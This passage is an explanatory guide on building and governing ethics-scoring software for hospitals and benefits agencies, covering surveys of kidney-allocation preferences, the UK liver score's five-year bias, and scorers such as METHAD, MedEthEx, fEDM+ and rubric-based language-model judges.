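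The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that reach that number, so favouring one patient never reduces the number of transplants. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, both the original and the adapted software matched about 62% of pairs. The original matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted version matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because they have a type O patient or a type AB donor.

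Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The matches hardly changed, so they depended on the order of the profiles rather than the size of the gaps between scores. Designers of an ethics-scoring module cannot rely on this result if the module uses a threshold, such as 0.4, to separate objections from approvals, because the exact score then matters.

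Freedman and colleagues do not recommend these weights for real patients. Their respondents may not represent the public and had no expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted a past cancer, which looks like a judgment about blame. A hospital might accept that most people think this way and still refuse to build that judgment into its software.

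### Whether the answers hold still

People who take a survey usually answer each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

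For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the larger study, stability was 99% or more for pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% for controversial pairs. A person with 86% stability who was asked about the same pair twice would give different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14, assuming the two answers are independent). Accidental choices probably explain little of this inconsistency, because the software in the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

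Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most on the choices they considered difficult. A label from a single session is therefore least dependable in the cases where a hospital would most want a module's help. The study looked at individuals, though, and a group's overall preference may stay steady while its members change their minds.

Wavering also affects the models that builders fit to people's answers. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to different sessions with the same person, the models made significantly different predictions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) raises a related difficulty with active learning, in which software chooses each new question based on earlier answers. How well this works depends on how much people's answers vary and on what the software assumes about their preferences. For example, if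 the software assumes that people add up points for each feature, but one respondent refuses to consider drinking habits, well-chosen questions will give a precise estimate of how she trades drinking habits off against other features, even though she never makes that trade-off.

Anyone who collects labels should ask the same people to label some of the hard cases again a week or more later, and keep both sets of answers. A short written reason with each answer helps to distinguish a change of mind from a guess.

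### A value choice inside the UK liver score

A survey at least makes it obvious that someone is choosing values, but in the UK's liver-allocation score, an important value choice looked like a technical detail. The score estimates medical benefit and is not an ethics-scoring module, but it ranks patients for a scarce treatment, and a module's builder could easily overlook a value choice in the same way.

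Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by need. Then NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, began matching livers to adult patients nationally. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* states the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the scheme's two statistical models, one estimating survival on the list and the other survival after a transplant. A patient's Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two estimates, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

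Younger patients did not score well, although they usually have more years to gain from a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to the models counting survival only over the next five years, the period for which the developers had ready access to data. About 85% of recipients live at least five years after a transplant, so expected survival within that period is around 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon someone would die without a transplant, and younger patients tend to survive longer without one.

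Take two invented patients, Leila, who is 30, and Martin, who is 62.

| Expected years of life | Leila | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| With a transplant | 36 | 14 |
| Gain over a lifetime | **30** | **12** |
| Without a transplant, counting only the next five years | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| With a transplant, counting only the next five years | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Gain over five years | **0.8** | **2.6** |

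Leila gains more than twice as much as Martin over a lifetime, but Martin gains more than three times as much over five years. A patient group described this effect in official feedback in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Attia, Webb and colleagues later modelled it in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* (2024). PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes their finding that the predicted benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the list, exceeded that for many younger patients with severe disease.

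*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), the *Lancet* analysis, concerned a separate fault, which affected patients with liver cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, so nobody could see the problem by reading either model alone. Researchers found it only when they simulated patients.

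Narayanan and colleagues say follow-up studies confirm that the scheme saved more lives than the system it replaced, but they suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain this. The patient organisations also accept that fewer people die waiting. But preventing deaths on the list and gaining years of life can favour different patients, as with Leila and Martin. The five-year limit settled that conflict without anyone having to defend the result.

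Changes have come slowly. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it removed whether a patient was in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. A formal review of the scheme followed. The charity PSC Support responded to the draft report in *NLOS*, a statement of 29 September 2025. It endorsed recommendations that age should not enter the new score as an unadjusted variable, that a needs-based score should include quality of life, and that patients should have a score calculator and a way to appeal. It also complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, would lead its implementation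 with Lisa Mumford.

### Why justice is the hardest principle to encode

A doctor can judge autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence largely from one patient's circumstances, but to judge justice she has to know who else needs the same bed, liver or money. A module that receives one case at a time does not have that information.

More information would not resolve the difficulty, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about fair shares. Suppose one liver is available, it suits both Leila and Martin, and everyone accepts the lifetime figures above.

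| Rule | Idea behind it | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Help whoever would die soonest | The worst-off person has the strongest claim | Martin |
| Gain the most years of life | The best overall result is the fairest use of a scarce organ | Leila |
| Give equal chances | Each person's life has an equal claim, however long it may last | Whoever wins a lottery |

Each of these answers follows correctly from its rule. The rules also need further choices before software can apply them. "Worst off" might mean the person nearest to death, which favours Martin, or the person who has had the fewest years of life, which favours Leila. A five-year limit changes the result of the rule about years of life from Leila to Martin, so a hospital could say it maximises benefit while in practice helping the sickest first.

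Quality of life raises a similar problem. The patient organisations want the score to reflect how badly people live while they wait, and they quote transplant recipients who could not work or sleep. Counting that suffering raises a patient's priority. Some systems instead count quality of life after treatment, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that this can lower the priority of disabled people. A specification that only lists "quality of life" as a factor could produce either effect.

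Some ideas of fairness are hard to turn into a score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the bias against the young especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older patients more often fall ill through choices such as drinking. To score that difference, a committee would have to set a penalty for drinking, which would be an unpleasant task. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours utilitarian rules partly because they are easier to compute, and that a society should adopt such rules only through a democratic process. Their argument is stronger for a national liver scheme than for one ward's software, but a supplier's default rule for sharing beds has no more authority than a national rule adopted without that process.

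### Handling moral disagreement

Some disagreements that seem to be about values are about facts. Two doctors who disagree about whether to ventilate a patient for another week may differ only on his chance of recovery, and more information may lead them to agree. A deployer can handle disagreements about values with several methods, and most modules will need more than one.

Fixed limits suit questions that the law has already settled, such as whether to give treatment that a legally binding advance directive rules out. The module can then show the limit instead of a score. Fixed limits work less well in borderline cases, where a person has to interpret the wording. For instance, staff may disagree about whether one more week counts as "long-term" ventilation.

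In a weighted score, a high rating on one principle can offset a low rating on another. Suppose a module rates the extra week at 0 for autonomy, 0.6 for beneficence and 0.4 for non-maleficence. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 0.20, which is below the hospital's threshold of 0.4, so the module flags the extra week. If autonomy and beneficence swap weights, the total is 0.44 and the module no longer flags it, although nothing about the patient has changed. Before approving any weights, a committee should check which of its familiar cases would get a different verdict if the weights changed slightly.

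Separate scores for each principle show this conflict. The consultant sees 0, 0.6 and 0.4 and can tell that the treatment might help a man who has refused it. But she has more to read, and separate scores cannot set off an alarm until the hospital decides how to combine them. The hospital could set the module to object whenever any principle scores below 0.2, but then one low score overrides the others, and the module will object often.

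Reporting disagreement works best when a panel supplies the labels. If five people rate a stoppage of benefit at 0.9 and five rate it at 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had rated it at 0.5. The average therefore can't distinguish a split panel from one in which everyone is unsure. The module's training data should keep the individual ratings, and its output should show the caseworker the split. One of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs divided respondents 53% to 47%. One patient would gain 20 years of life, and the other would gain 10 but had an elderly dependant and had waited longer. A single ranking turns that near-tie into a clear priority. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reanalyses the Duke University team's survey data using a method that economists had used to model demand for cars, which allows preferences to vary between people.

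A deployer could also send a reviewer every case on which the panel is widely split. This keeps the disagreement visible, but it moves the hardest work back to staff, and the module will save little time if half the cases divide the panel.

### Actor, deed and consequence

A standard can also be organised around the agent-deed-consequence model instead of the four principles. This model divides a moral judgment into evaluations of the person acting, the action and its results, which correspond to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, propose rating each part from −2 to +2, with 0 where information is missing. The model predicts a positive judgment when all three parts are positive and a negative one when all three are negative.

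Coin and Dubljević use the model to criticise METHAD. They argue that beneficence and non-maleficence both largely measure results, so METHAD counts consequences twice and gives too little weight to duties and character. They also argue that Meier and colleagues interpreted its output without a neutral midpoint, which biases the results towards treatment. A deployer can correct for the missing midpoint by treating a middle band of scores as undecided, as the benefits agency does when it refers cases between 0.4 and 0.7 to a caseworker. A score of 0 should not stand for both "no information" and "evenly balanced", because a reviewer would need to phone for the missing information in the first case and make a judgment in the second.

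Rating the actor is riskier in public services than in ordinary moral life. Coin and Dubljević give "is a particular person more worthy of saving?" as an example of a question about agents. In the benefits case, a builder might rate the claimant's character and mark her down for missing two assessments, even though the agency's decision is under review. Rating the agency as the actor would be safer, for example on whether it made a genuine effort to reach her. Stopping her payments without a call might then score −1 for the actor, −1 for the deed and −2 for the consequences, which gives a clear objection.

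Mixed cases are harder because the model gives no verdict until someone weights its parts. For example, an agency that acts in good faith may break its own notice rule but prevent a large overpayment. Coin and Dubljević would begin with only unambiguous cases, where a module is least needed. They also fault METHAD for leaving out fairness, but their own model has no separate part for it, so a builder would have to fit it under deeds or consequences.

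Lozano values the model because it reflects how people actually judge, but adds that it doesn't show those judgments are justified. The same caution applies to the kidney survey. If people routinely think worse of a heavy drinker, a module can reproduce that accurately, but the hospital still has to decide whether it should. The model may be most useful as a check on a module built from the four principles, since the builder can use it to see whether the standard misses a broken promise or an act of bad faith.

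### What to write down and who should approve it

The deployer should have a short document that a patient's relative or a claimant's adviser could follow. It should record:

- the decisions the module may score, and the legal limits that override any score
- who supplied the labels, how the deployer recruited them, what information they saw and what question they answered
- each factor and its weight, with a reason, and each factor left out on purpose
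- what every estimate measures and over what period, such as survival over five years or over a lifetime
- the rule of fair distribution, if the module compares people, and the main rules the deployer rejected
- how the module treats split opinions and missing information
- the scores for a set of invented cases like Leila's and Martin's, including people whom the standard might disadvantage
- the date of the next review and the name of the person who can order a change before then

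The invented cases deserve the most attention. Two worked examples of patients could have revealed the liver score's effect on young people, which a list of 28 inputs would not have shown.

The supplier can draft the technical parts of the document but should not approve the standard, because it is not accountable to the people the module scores. In a hospital, the ethics committee and patient representatives should agree the factors and weights, lawyers should confirm the limits, and the board should sign the result. If quality of life is a factor, the group agreeing the standard needs to include disabled patients. In a benefits agency, claimants' organisations can fill the patients' role and a senior official can sign. But if the standard would shift money between groups in a way the legislation does not authorise, the decision belongs to ministers or the legislature.

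Members who disagree with the final version should be able to put their reasons in the document. The patient group that warned about the five-year limit in 2015 was right. If its dissent had been on record, with a date for checking it against real offers, managers would have had a reason to look at recipients' ages in the scheme's first year.

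## Building a scorer from explicit principles

Once a deployer has approved a standard, someone has to turn it into software that takes in a case and returns a score. The oldest method is to represent the principles in the program as named quantities, such as benefit, harm and autonomy, and write or learn a rule that combines them. Anyone who can read the rule can compare it with the standard.

### A rule learned from four cases

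Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, started with Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure. For each person an action would affect, the user enters how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The team moved on from Jeremy because adding up pleasure can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

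They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no method except intuition for settling conflicts between duties. The team built MedEthEx, a program that gives advice when patients refuse treatment, to try to learn such a method from cases.

For each refusal, MedEthEx compares two actions: accepting it, or trying again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on the patient is never an option. Each action gets a number for each of three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one training case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The published definitions give roughly these values:

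| Duty | Accept his refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | −2 (severe harm that staff could have prevented) | +2 |
| Beneficence | −2 (the antibiotic would have greatly improved his life) | +2 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 (his decision is fully autonomous) | −1 |

Simple addition gives −2 for accepting and +3 for trying again, but the ethicists chose accepting because a competent adult has the final say over his own body.

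The team used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules. They gave the program four cases in which one action was preferable to the other, plus four counterexamples made by swapping the two actions. The program searched for a rule that fitted all four cases and none of the counterexamples. Under the rule it found, staff should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some preventable harm or give up a large improvement in the patient's quality of life. Otherwise, they should accept the refusal.

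Anderson and colleagues chose this method partly because they thought fixed weights could not capture how the duties interact. Their own rule supports this. Let *a*, *h* and *b* be the weights for autonomy, harm and benefit. If a fully autonomous refusal is to override the greatest harm and the greatest lost benefit, as in the antibiotic case, 3*a* must exceed 4*h* + 4*b*. If slight harm alone is to override a doubtful refusal, 2*h* must exceed 2*a*. No positive weights meet both conditions.

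The rule is also short enough to check completely. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the rule recommends trying again in seven of them. But the small number of cases explains why four examples were enough. The correct answers came from the team's own ethicist and from published work by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the team accepted that the program could learn only where experts agree. MedEthEx therefore showed that a short rule can reproduce a consensus on one narrow question.

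Most of the difficulty lies in the inputs. A refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of external pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or a passing fear. MedEthEx derives its numbers from the user's answers to a series of questions, but a person still has to judge whether the man's belief is settled or his fear will pass. If that judgment is wrong, the rule will return the wrong advice, and nothing in the output will show the error. *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Anderson, 2015) later described drawing out principles through an automated dialogue with an ethicist.

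### METHAD's twenty inputs

METHAD covers a much wider range of cases, including treatment of minors, advance directives and requests for futile care. Meier and colleagues chose its inputs by looking for the facts that usually matter when clinical ethics committees discuss a case. They settled on twenty because a longer form would burden staff and a shorter one would produce generic advice.

The form begins with the patient's present health and likely future without the treatment, because these can affect how much an extra month of life would mean to the patient. The next questions cover how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, and how likely each effect is. The questions about harm follow the same pattern, but also cover the patient's willingness to take the risk. A slider records whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. METHAD has no built-in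 quality-of-life questionnaire, because the best questionnaire depends on the illness. Staff choose one and enter the result, so two wards that use different questionnaires could get different scores for similar patients.

The autonomy questions follow the order that doctors already use. If the patient can decide, the patient's preference counts. If not, METHAD uses an advance directive and how closely it fits the present decision, then a relative or other surrogate and how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD considers only benefit and harm. Staff can rate the patient's capacity as full, moderate, marginal or absent, although doctors normally make a yes-or-no judgment. Meier and colleagues describe the two middle levels as experimental.

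METHAD leaves out justice because including it would require choosing among libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories of fair distribution, and health systems differ in which they follow. In Britain, the NHS gives considerable weight to the health gained for the money spent, while health care in the United States has traditionally left more to individual choice. National guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed. METHAD therefore leaves questions such as cost to the user.

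### How the graph produces a score

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each point, or node, stands for something a person can name. It has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others stand for ideas such as autonomy or beneficence. Each link has a positive or negative weight. When the first node rises, a positive weight raises the second node and a negative weight lowers it.

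The calculation runs in rounds:

1. Each node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its link and adds up the results.
2. An S-shaped function converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The node passes the new number along its outgoing links.
4. The rounds continue until the numbers settle, and the final value of the output node is the score.

An invented example with a single node shows the arithmetic. It uses a common S-shaped function, output = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 0.9 with a weight of 2, and a harm of 0.1 with a weight of −2. The sum is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × −2) = 1.6, so the score is 0.83. If the patient refuses, the refusal adds 1 multiplied by its own weight to the sum.

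| Weight of the refusal | Sum | Score | Verdict with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 1.6 | 0.83 | Treat |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Treat |
| −3 | −1.4 | 0.20 | Do not treat |

With a weight of −1, the refusal lowers the score, but the node still recommends treating a patient who has said no. The verdict changes only if the weight is more negative than −1.6. A weight of −3 corrects the verdict for this patient, but the same weight has to work for every patient and may cause a problem for others. If a patient with moderate capacity refuses and the input is 0.5 instead of 1, the sum is 0.1 and the score is 0.52, which slightly favours treatment.

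The ethicists on the METHAD team advised on which nodes to include and which to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and keeps those that produce scores closest to the labels. It combines them into new sets, with occasional random changes, and repeats this until the results stop improving. This lets the team avoid arguing over how much a refusal should count, but it also means that nobody has approved the weight it gets. A committee that follows the advice in the previous section would need to read the learned weights and be able to reject them.

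Meier and colleagues considered two alternatives, a deep neural network and if-then rules like those in MedEthEx. The network would have needed far more cases, and its internal parts would have had no clear meaning. The rules are easy to read, but the team thought they struggled with unclear cases and would grow into a long, convoluted list as more factors came in. That is a fair criticism of MedEthEx, which covers only one kind of dilemma, but METHAD went wrong on that same kind of dilemma.

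### How well METHAD matched its labels

The dataset has 69 cases from published collections. The labels came from the solutions those collections suggested. Where a collection gave none, the team's ethicists estimated what a committee would decide. The team also added copies of cases with a single value changed, to help the program learn which facts matter.

The team tested METHAD by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with a different split each time. Each of the three splits used two thirds of the cases for training and kept the same mix of case types in both parts. Because genetic algorithms involve chance, the team trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. A score of 0.5 or more counted as approval.

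METHAD agreed with the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Its scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. A score can be close to its label and still count as a disagreement, as with 0.45 against 0.6, or be far from it and count as agreement, as with 0.55 against 1.0.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in test |
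|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The gap between training and testing is unsurprising, because each model had more links to weight than cases to learn from (46, or two thirds of 69, before counting the altered copies). The figures for single case types are also unreliable, since a test on the nine futile-treatment cases involves only about three at a time. Even so, a hospital that wanted help with futile treatment would learn more from the 60% than from the overall 75%. Three mental-health cases are too few to test the module in that area.

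Meier and colleagues present METHAD as a proof of concept and say the database would need hundreds more cases. Their technical paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), describes the match with the ethicists' answers as fairly good and suggests informal guidance and teaching as possible uses. The *METHAD* page of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich lists the project as finished.

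### The error on competent refusals

METHAD failed most clearly on cases where a competent patient refused treatment that would help them greatly, such as a Jehovah's Witness declining a blood transfusion. In these cases, its score for treating was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. If the label was 0.1, for instance, the score would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, so the larger errors would have turned an objection to treatment into an approval.

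The team traced the problem to the training cases. Many of them paired a treatment that had large, likely gains and few side effects with a label strongly in favour of going ahead. METHAD learned this pattern well, but too few cases showed a refusal outweighing all of those gains. In terms of the invented example, the learned weight was nearer to −1 than to −3.

To correct the error, Meier and colleagues added more altered cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. Refusals have the best test result in the table, probably because of this correction. *METHAD*, the project's web page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, shows how the score changes in a corrected case. It first jumps because the medical benefit is enormous, then falls below the threshold once the patient's full capacity takes effect. The jump comes first because some values reach the output in fewer rounds than others, so the graph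 isn't a record of deliberation.

Adding cases makes the error less likely but doesn't rule it out. At 92%, some refusals still fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and an unusually large benefit might outweigh a refusal again. A fixed limit would be safer. The module would check for a valid refusal by a competent adult before calculating anything, using a MedEthEx-style rule for that settled question and a weighted graph for the rest.

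The team found this error because the right answer was clear. In the futile-treatment or mental-health cases, where ethicists disagree more, a similar bias could pass as a reasonable opinion. Builders can look for such biases by grouping cases by type and checking whether the scores in each group are all above or all below the labels. An average difference of 0.23 doesn't show this because it ignores direction.

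### Graded risk and formal checks

*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) returns to if-then rules but replaces true and false with degrees. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. For example, an illness rated 6 out of 10 might count as 0.7 "medium" and 0.3 "high".

The worked example resembles MedEthEx's. A care robot brings medicine to a competent patient, who refuses it, and the robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The inputs are the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, both rated from 0 to 10. One set of rules converts these ratings into a low, medium or high risk of harm, and another converts the risk into an action. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the strength of the rule's weakest condition to give the strength of its conclusion. If severity is "medium" to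 a degree of 0.95 and mental condition is "bad" to a degree of 0.9, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 gives "high risk" a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Experts write fEDM+'s rules by hand, and the rules can give very different answers from MedEthEx. If the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons is in good mental condition, fEDM+ combines that with the high severity to rate his case as medium risk, and the robot tries again later. Under MedEthEx's rule, staff accept his decision. fEDM+ has no input for whether a refusal is autonomous, and mental condition is a poor substitute.

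Each rule also has a label naming the principles behind it, such as autonomy for the rule that accepts a refusal when risk is low. When the system recommends an action, it adds up the strengths of the rules it used under each principle:

score for a principle = sum of (rule activation × certainty factor)

The result depends on how the rules were labelled, even though it looks like an explanation of how much each principle mattered. In the worked case, every rule with a non-maleficence label also has a beneficence label, so non-maleficence can never score higher than beneficence, whatever happens to the patient. An auditor should check for such patterns before interpreting the scores.

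The framework stands out for its formal verification. Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conditions lead to which conclusions, and trace every state the system can reach. This can reveal missing links, contradictions, circular rules and duplicates. They also check that every principle has at least one rule and that no two rules with conflicting principles apply at once. The six original rules, which become twelve when each combination has its own line, pass all these tests.

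Those tests show that the rules fit together, which is useful because contradictory rules could make a module behave unpredictably. However, rules can pass the tests and still be wrong. For a patient in a bad mental condition, the original rules rate the risk as low if the illness is mild and high if it is moderate, skipping medium. The structural checks did not flag this jump, and a later version of the rules rates the mild case as medium.

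Dyoub and Lisi found a larger gap when they compared the model with three sets of expectations, representing a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. All three sets included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, but the model had no input for these consequences. It also lacked nine rules that the three sets contained. Dyoub and Lisi added the missing input and rules, then compared the results again for a case with an estimated risk of 63.1%, in which the model recommended trying again now.

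| Viewpoint | Preferred action at this risk | Similarity required | Similarity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Try again later | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Clinician | Try again now | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Hospital ethics board | Try again later | 0.80 | 0.49 |

None of the three viewpoints was satisfied. Dyoub and Lisi propose raising the certainty factors of the rules for trying now and trying later. That may improve the figures, but the viewpoints call for different actions, and changing the factors cannot determine which viewpoint should take priority.

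In another check, the patient advocate expected the system to accept a refusal with a strength above 0.70, but the strength was only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising one certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9, which they calculate would bring the strength to 0.72. However, their calculation leaves out the certainty factor of the final rule, which is 0.88 in the revised model. Including it, as their formula requires, gives 0.72 × 0.88 = 0.63, which is still below 0.70. Someone should therefore recheck the calculations, even in a system designed for verification.

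The definition of a valid model is also lenient. The output only has to satisfy one viewpoint in each possible case, and that viewpoint can change from case to case. A module could match the clinician's view in one case and the patient advocate's in the next, follow no consistent standard, and still count as valid. A deployer could instead specify which viewpoint governs each type of decision.

Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge that the rules depend on the experts who write them and that the number of rules can grow quickly. Two inputs with three levels each make nine combinations, while twenty such inputs, as many as METHAD has, would make about 3.5 billion. Dyoub and Lisi also suggest that the framework could check the actions of other AI systems and block those whose risk is too high, but they have not tested this.

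### Keeping the ethical component separate

Kulkarni and Ramanathan's *GRAILS* offers a model for engineering a scorer. GRAILS is a filter that sits between an application and its data and controls how much of the data a user may see. It rates the sensitivity of the data and the trustworthiness of the user as low, moderate or high, then uses a table to look up how to treat the data for that combination. In a demonstration on open government data from the Indian state of Karnataka, a moderately trusted user asked for figures on male prisoners and on barren land. The filter disguised the prisoner figures and left the land figures unchanged.

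The filter handles only privacy and does not judge decisions, so it is not an ethics-scoring module. It is also not purely rule-based, because a language model helps to determine how much protection the data need. But keeping the rules separate from the application would suit an ethics-scoring module well. The application passes its request to the filter and needs little change itself, so a deployer can revise the table without rewriting the application. A benefits agency could update its ethical rules without changing its case-management system. GRAILS also produces a score for how much of the data it altered. Masking everything would give the highest score but make the data useless, so the score does not measure how ethical the result is, though a careless reader might take it that way.

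### What an auditor can and cannot see

Auditors can examine scorers built on explicit principles in detail. With MedEthEx, they can list every possible case and its verdict. With METHAD, they can read each weight, change one fact about a patient and see how the score changes. If a patient's age lowers the score through an unintended link, they can identify the link and ask for its removal.

Although an auditor can read each of the 54 weights, no one can work out their combined effect over many rounds just by looking at them, so she still has to run cases. She needs to run them on the exact version in use, because the METHAD team trained 30 models in its tests and separately trained models may give different results for the same patient. The names on the nodes can also mislead. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* praises METHAD's transparency but points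 out that METHAD leaves terms such as "autonomy" and "best interest" poorly defined, so users from different backgrounds may understand them differently. The paper also calls the 0.5 cut-off arbitrary.

The more serious limitation is that METHAD can't take account of facts that have no input field. Suppose the daughter of the man on the ventilator is flying home and will land tomorrow morning, and he once told a nurse that he wanted to see her before he died. A consultant might well keep him on the ventilator for one more night, even though his directive rules out long-term ventilation. METHAD has no field for the flight, so he gets the same score as a man in the same condition who has no visitor coming. Adjusting the weights can't separate the two cases, and nothing in the graph would show the auditor that a fact is missing.

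A missing field can also distort what a module learns. Meier and colleagues say a version of METHAD with no input for whether treatment might reduce quality of life would learn to recommend treatment whenever the gain in life expectancy was large enough and the patient consented, even if treatment meant an extra year of excruciating pain. They say only larger clinical trials can show whether twenty inputs are enough.

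A deployer can reduce the risk by asking "Does anything else matter in this case?" before the score appears. If the doctor writes that the daughter lands at eight, the module should withhold its score and refer the case to a person, because the score would leave out the fact that may decide it. The hospital should keep these answers and review them every few months. If relatives' travel keeps coming up, the form needs another field, and the builders will have to collect new cases and retrain the weights.

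## Building a scorer on a language model

A scorer built on a language model takes the case as ordinary text, so anything that staff write down can affect the score. A doctor can type "his daughter lands at eight tomorrow", a fact that METHAD had no field for. But it is much harder to find out how that fact affected the score. An auditor can read the 54 weights in METHAD's graph, while a language model has billions of weights, hardly any of which means anything on its own.

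### From case file to score

The scorer works in four steps:

1. Staff or the host system describe the case in words, including the proposed action, the relevant facts and anything still unknown.
2. The builder supplies the standard. It can be a paragraph on the four principles, the agency's own guidance, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached.
3. The prompt asks the model to judge the case and give reasons, ideally with the line in the file that supports each one.
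4. Ordinary code converts the answer into a score and compares it with the thresholds.

The quickest version skips the rubric and asks the model for a number between 0 and 1. A caseworker who gets 0.45 from such a module can't tell whether the claimant's hospital stay counted at all. A rubric splits the judgment into smaller ones. An invented rubric for stopping the payments of the woman who missed two assessments might look like this:

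| Criterion | Points | Met in her case? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sent every letter to her current address | +6 | Yes |
| It also tried another way to reach her, such as a phone call | +4 | No |
| The letters warned that payments could stop | +5 | Yes |
| Her other income covers rent and food | +5 | Yes |
| The file shows a good reason for a missed assessment | −7 | Yes, she was in hospital |

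Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula for combining the items:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The score for this case is (6 + 5 + 5 − 7) / (6 + 4 + 5 + 5) = 9 / 20 = 0.45, so a caseworker phones her.

The size of the penalty can change the decision. If the agency had also tried to phone, the score would be 13 / 20 = 0.65. That is still under the upper threshold of 0.7, so the module can never approve a stoppage while the file contains a good reason for her absence. With a penalty of 5 instead of 7, the same case would score 0.75 and the module would approve the stoppage. Whoever signs off a rubric should work through extreme cases like this one. Another is a case that meets only the last criterion, which would score −0.35, so the code needs a floor at 0.

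Another weakness of a plain sum is that the warning earns its 5 points even if the letters went to an old address, where she could not have read them. The model also has to interpret each criterion. If the letters left out her flat number, the model might count them as not sent to her current address. The score would then fall to 3 / 20 = 0.15, and the referral would become an objection.

Dhole and colleagues measured how much a scorer's accuracy depends on the model that reads the criteria and on the form of its answer. Three open models rated 94 pairs of written arguments, and the researchers counted how often the better argument got the higher total. The models were right in 65% to 76% of pairs when they answered yes or no to each criterion, and in 71% to 90% when they gave marks from 1 to 10. Ties explain part of the gap, because two of the models gave both arguments the same yes-or-no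 total 17 times, and a tie counted as a miss. With marks, the smaller of two models from the same family was right in 90% of pairs, compared with 81% for the larger. Judging arguments is a different task from judging a stoppage, so a builder should try both answer forms on its own labelled cases before choosing one.

### Delphi and the crowd's judgments

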